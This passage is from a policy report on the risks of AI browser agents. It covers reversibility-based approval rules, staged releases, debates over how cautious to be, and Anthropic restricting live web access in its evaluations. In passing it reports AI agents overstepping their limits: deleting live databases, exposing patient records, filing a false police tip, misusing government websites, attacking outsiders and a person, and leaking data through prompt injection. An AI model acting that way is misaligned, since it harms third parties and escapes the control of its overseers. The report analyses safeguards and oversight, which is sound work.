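A simpler approach is to sort actions by whether someone can reverse them. The agent may read freely, but it needs approval to pay. Khoo and colleagues treat human confirmation of high-impact or irreversible actions as a fundamental requirement. For common errands, the sorting might look like this:

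| Action | Can someone undo it? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Open a public page | There is usually nothing to undo | Allow |
| Save a draft | Yes, the user can delete it | Allow |
| Reserve a table | Yes, if the user cancels in time | Allow within limits the user has set |
| Buy goods | Often, but someone pays for the return | Ask |
| Send an email or a police tip | No, though the sender can correct it | Ask |
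| Transfer money | Often not | Ask |

This method doesn't require an estimate of how often agents go wrong, which is a great advantage while nobody knows the rate. It also directs the user's attention to actions where a mistake would have lasting effects.

Stein describes agents that mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. He attributes these incidents to the agents having tools for irreversible actions. A model without such tools may be just as error-prone, but its errors can do less damage.

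The hard part is deciding which actions count as irreversible. Stein scores the stakes of a tool from 0 to 100, using an American database that rates how much decisions matter in each occupation. Software that lets an agent grade students in bulk counts as low-stakes on this scale, although a mistake could cause a student to fail. The score describes the kind of work a tool supports, not whether a particular click can be undone. No single score can be right for a general tool such as "click here", because the same tool can open a weather forecast or submit a visa application.

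Whether an action is reversible also depends on how soon somebody notices it. A user can cancel a wrong restaurant booking before the meal is due to start, but not after. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the Philadelphia tip. If detectives had acted on it in the first week, a correction would have come too late.

Developers and websites can make more actions reversible, which may take less effort than asking for more approvals. Khoo and colleagues recommend keeping earlier versions of stored files so that people can undo accidental changes. They also suggest that an agent should only propose payments, and that a separate program should carry them out. A mail program could also hold an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them. The delay would give a monitor or an attentive user time to step in, though it would not help a user who never looks at the outbox.

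Even reading carries risk, because a hijacked agent can leak private data just by opening a page, and nobody can undo the leak. Small, reversible actions can also cause harm when many agents take them. If thousands of agents each reserve four tables and cancel three, restaurants are left with empty seats even though each user can undo their own bookings.

### What can a staged release reveal?

In a staged release, a developer gives a new agent to a small group first and watches what happens before giving it to more people or expanding its powers. Anthropic and OpenAI both release some models to selected partners first and have delayed others, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), though neither has stopped developing new ones.

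Developers have also released browser agents in stages. Anthropic's Chrome extension began as a pilot and later opened to all paying customers, and OpenAI's cloud browser couldn't sign in to accounts at first. Developers can support these release decisions with test results in system cards, but they choose both the tests and what counts as a good enough result.

A staged release can reveal harms that test scores can't, because real customers do things that testers didn't imagine. How much it reveals depends on its size. If 1 task in 10,000 causes harm, a first stage of 10,000 tasks has a 63% chance of including at least one harmful task. The developer would need about 30,000 tasks to raise that chance to 95%. If the developer hears about only one harm in ten, because the rest fall on strangers who don't know whom to contact, it would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of hearing about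 at least one.

Pilot programs may also make an agent look safer than it is. Early customers are often enthusiasts who watch it closely, and criminals have little reason to plant instructions for an agent that hardly anyone uses. Both conditions change once the product is popular.

In 2026 the developer's own testing wasn't the safest stage, as staged release assumes it is. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, but that didn't protect the outsiders the model attacked during tests. Anthropic says the models in its July incidents had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring it adds for general release. The least protected versions therefore reached the live web, though nobody had planned it, so a careful staged release would have to start with the tests.

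### Four views of how cautious to be

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code without limits set by a person. Their main reason is that the risk to people grows as users hand over more control. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a Soviet missile attack and people found that it wasn't real by comparing several sources, a check that an agent with nobody in charge doesn't have.

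Their argument is strongest against the last step towards autonomy. An agent that does all the work but asks before it submits a form already provides most of the benefit. Letting it submit without asking saves a few seconds but removes the one point at which a person might have stopped the Philadelphia tip. But a person who approves everything without reading provides little control, so an agent that asks can still be autonomous in practice. Their position also doesn't rule out most browser agents, because these work within limits set by a developer. It applies more clearly to a standing agent that can rewrite its own instructions, like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

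Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a calmer view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. That would leave time to find out what goes wrong and to strengthen the institutions around it. They also argue that a model often lacks the context to identify a harmful request, since the same persuasive email could be marketing or fraud. They conclude that many defences belong outside the model, for instance in email filters.

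Some of the 2026 cases fit this view well. A spam filter stopped the police tip, a software maintainer refused malicious code, and banks blocked agents within weeks. Stein found that most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, which is consistent with slow adoption in risky areas. But he also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions, and action tools' share of use more than doubled in 15 months. If adoption is faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, institutions will have less time to adapt. Their approach also relies on outsiders for much of the defense, including police departments and volunteers, who aren't paid for it.

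Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, told security chiefs in December 2025 to block AI browsers for now. It was worried about prompt injection, mistaken actions, and browsers sending sensitive data from open pages to the developer's servers. The argument for waiting is strongest when the size of the risk is unknown, because a company can quickly lift a block but can't undo a leak of customer data.

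Delaying the use of agents also has a cost. With the same invented figures as before, suppose 1,000 employees would each give an agent five tasks a day for 120 working days. Blocking agents for that period would cost the company $600,000 in lost time savings and prevent 60 harms. The company would lose $300,000 overall if each harm cost $5,000, but save $600,000 if each cost $20,000. A firm that handles medical records should therefore be more willing to block agents than one that would use them mostly to compare office furniture. Gartner's advice has also become harder to follow literally, since agents now run inside ordinary browsers such as Chrome. A company would have to control extensions and features, and could allow agents to read pages while blocking tasks that require logging in.

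Developers have a good argument that releasing agents with safeguards might reduce harm. If they withheld these products, some people would turn to free programs such as OpenClaw, which run with whatever protection the user installs, instead of a browser that filters hostile pages and asks before paying. Developers also learn from real use, and attacks on Anthropic's best-protected browser agents succeed much less often than they did in its first pilot.

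This argument works for people who would otherwise use a riskier agent. But more people would have filled in the form themselves, and for them the product adds a risk. The developer also earns money from the product, chooses its safeguards and publishes most of the evidence that they work, while much of the remaining harm falls on outsiders.

The four views conflict less than they seem to. Mitchell and her colleagues object to removing human control, and most commercial browser agents keep that control, at least by default. Gartner advises employers, who can wait, while Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about society over decades. They disagree most sharply about whether human approval and outside defences will keep working once agents are common.

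### Why did Anthropic take its own tests offline?

In August 2026, Anthropic began running its hacking evaluations offline by default. In October, after it found the false tip and the milder cases, it restricted live internet access across all its internal evaluations. The Tribune reports that, to the company's knowledge, none of the new cases involved customer data or Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic's customers had apparently lost nothing, so the restriction mainly protects third parties, including the government agencies whose websites Claude had misused.

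Anthropic kept web access in its products. It said in August that its new rules for hacking tests didn't apply to customers using models with safeguards, and the October restriction covered internal evaluations. The Tribune mentions no matching limit for customers, only changes to Claude's web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. Anthropic has offered web search on all its paid plans since May 2025. Willison (2025) found at the time that when he pasted a link into a chat, Claude identified itself when it fetched the page and seemed to obey robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to ask programs to stay away. Website owners can therefore easily refuse access, though only to that tool.

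The company can reasonably defend selling access that it no longer trusts in its own tests, though this may look inconsistent. A test can often use an imitation website, so live access adds little and even a small risk may outweigh the benefit. A customer who wants to book a table for Friday, however, needs an agent that can reach the real restaurant. The hacking tests also ran without the safeguards that customers get.

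The defence is stronger for hacking than for false forms. The hacking filters aren't designed to catch false forms, and Anthropic's newer tools have stopped them only in known cases. Incentives could also explain the company's choice, since taking tests offline only makes the results somewhat less accurate, while Anthropic would lose revenue if it took customers offline. Both explanations fit what the company did, and it may have had both reasons.

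Publishing the rate of unsanctioned actions in customers' sessions would help show whether agents deserve more trust in the products than in the tests. Anthropic hasn't promised to do this as part of its continuing review, which covers evaluations, training and the company's own use of agents, according to The Tribune. Reviewing customers' sessions would raise privacy problems, but Anthropic could ask customers to volunteer their sessions or publish totals from its automatic blocks.

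Anthropic set no date for restoring access, and it is unclear whether it has restored any since. It first requires reliable safeguards and monitoring, a condition that is hard to meet offline because a model may behave differently on an imitation website than on a real one. Anthropic could restore access in steps, starting with read-only visits to approved sites and having a person check every form before the model submits it. Each step would again put a few other people's websites at risk, so Anthropic would need to tell the owners quickly when something went wrong.
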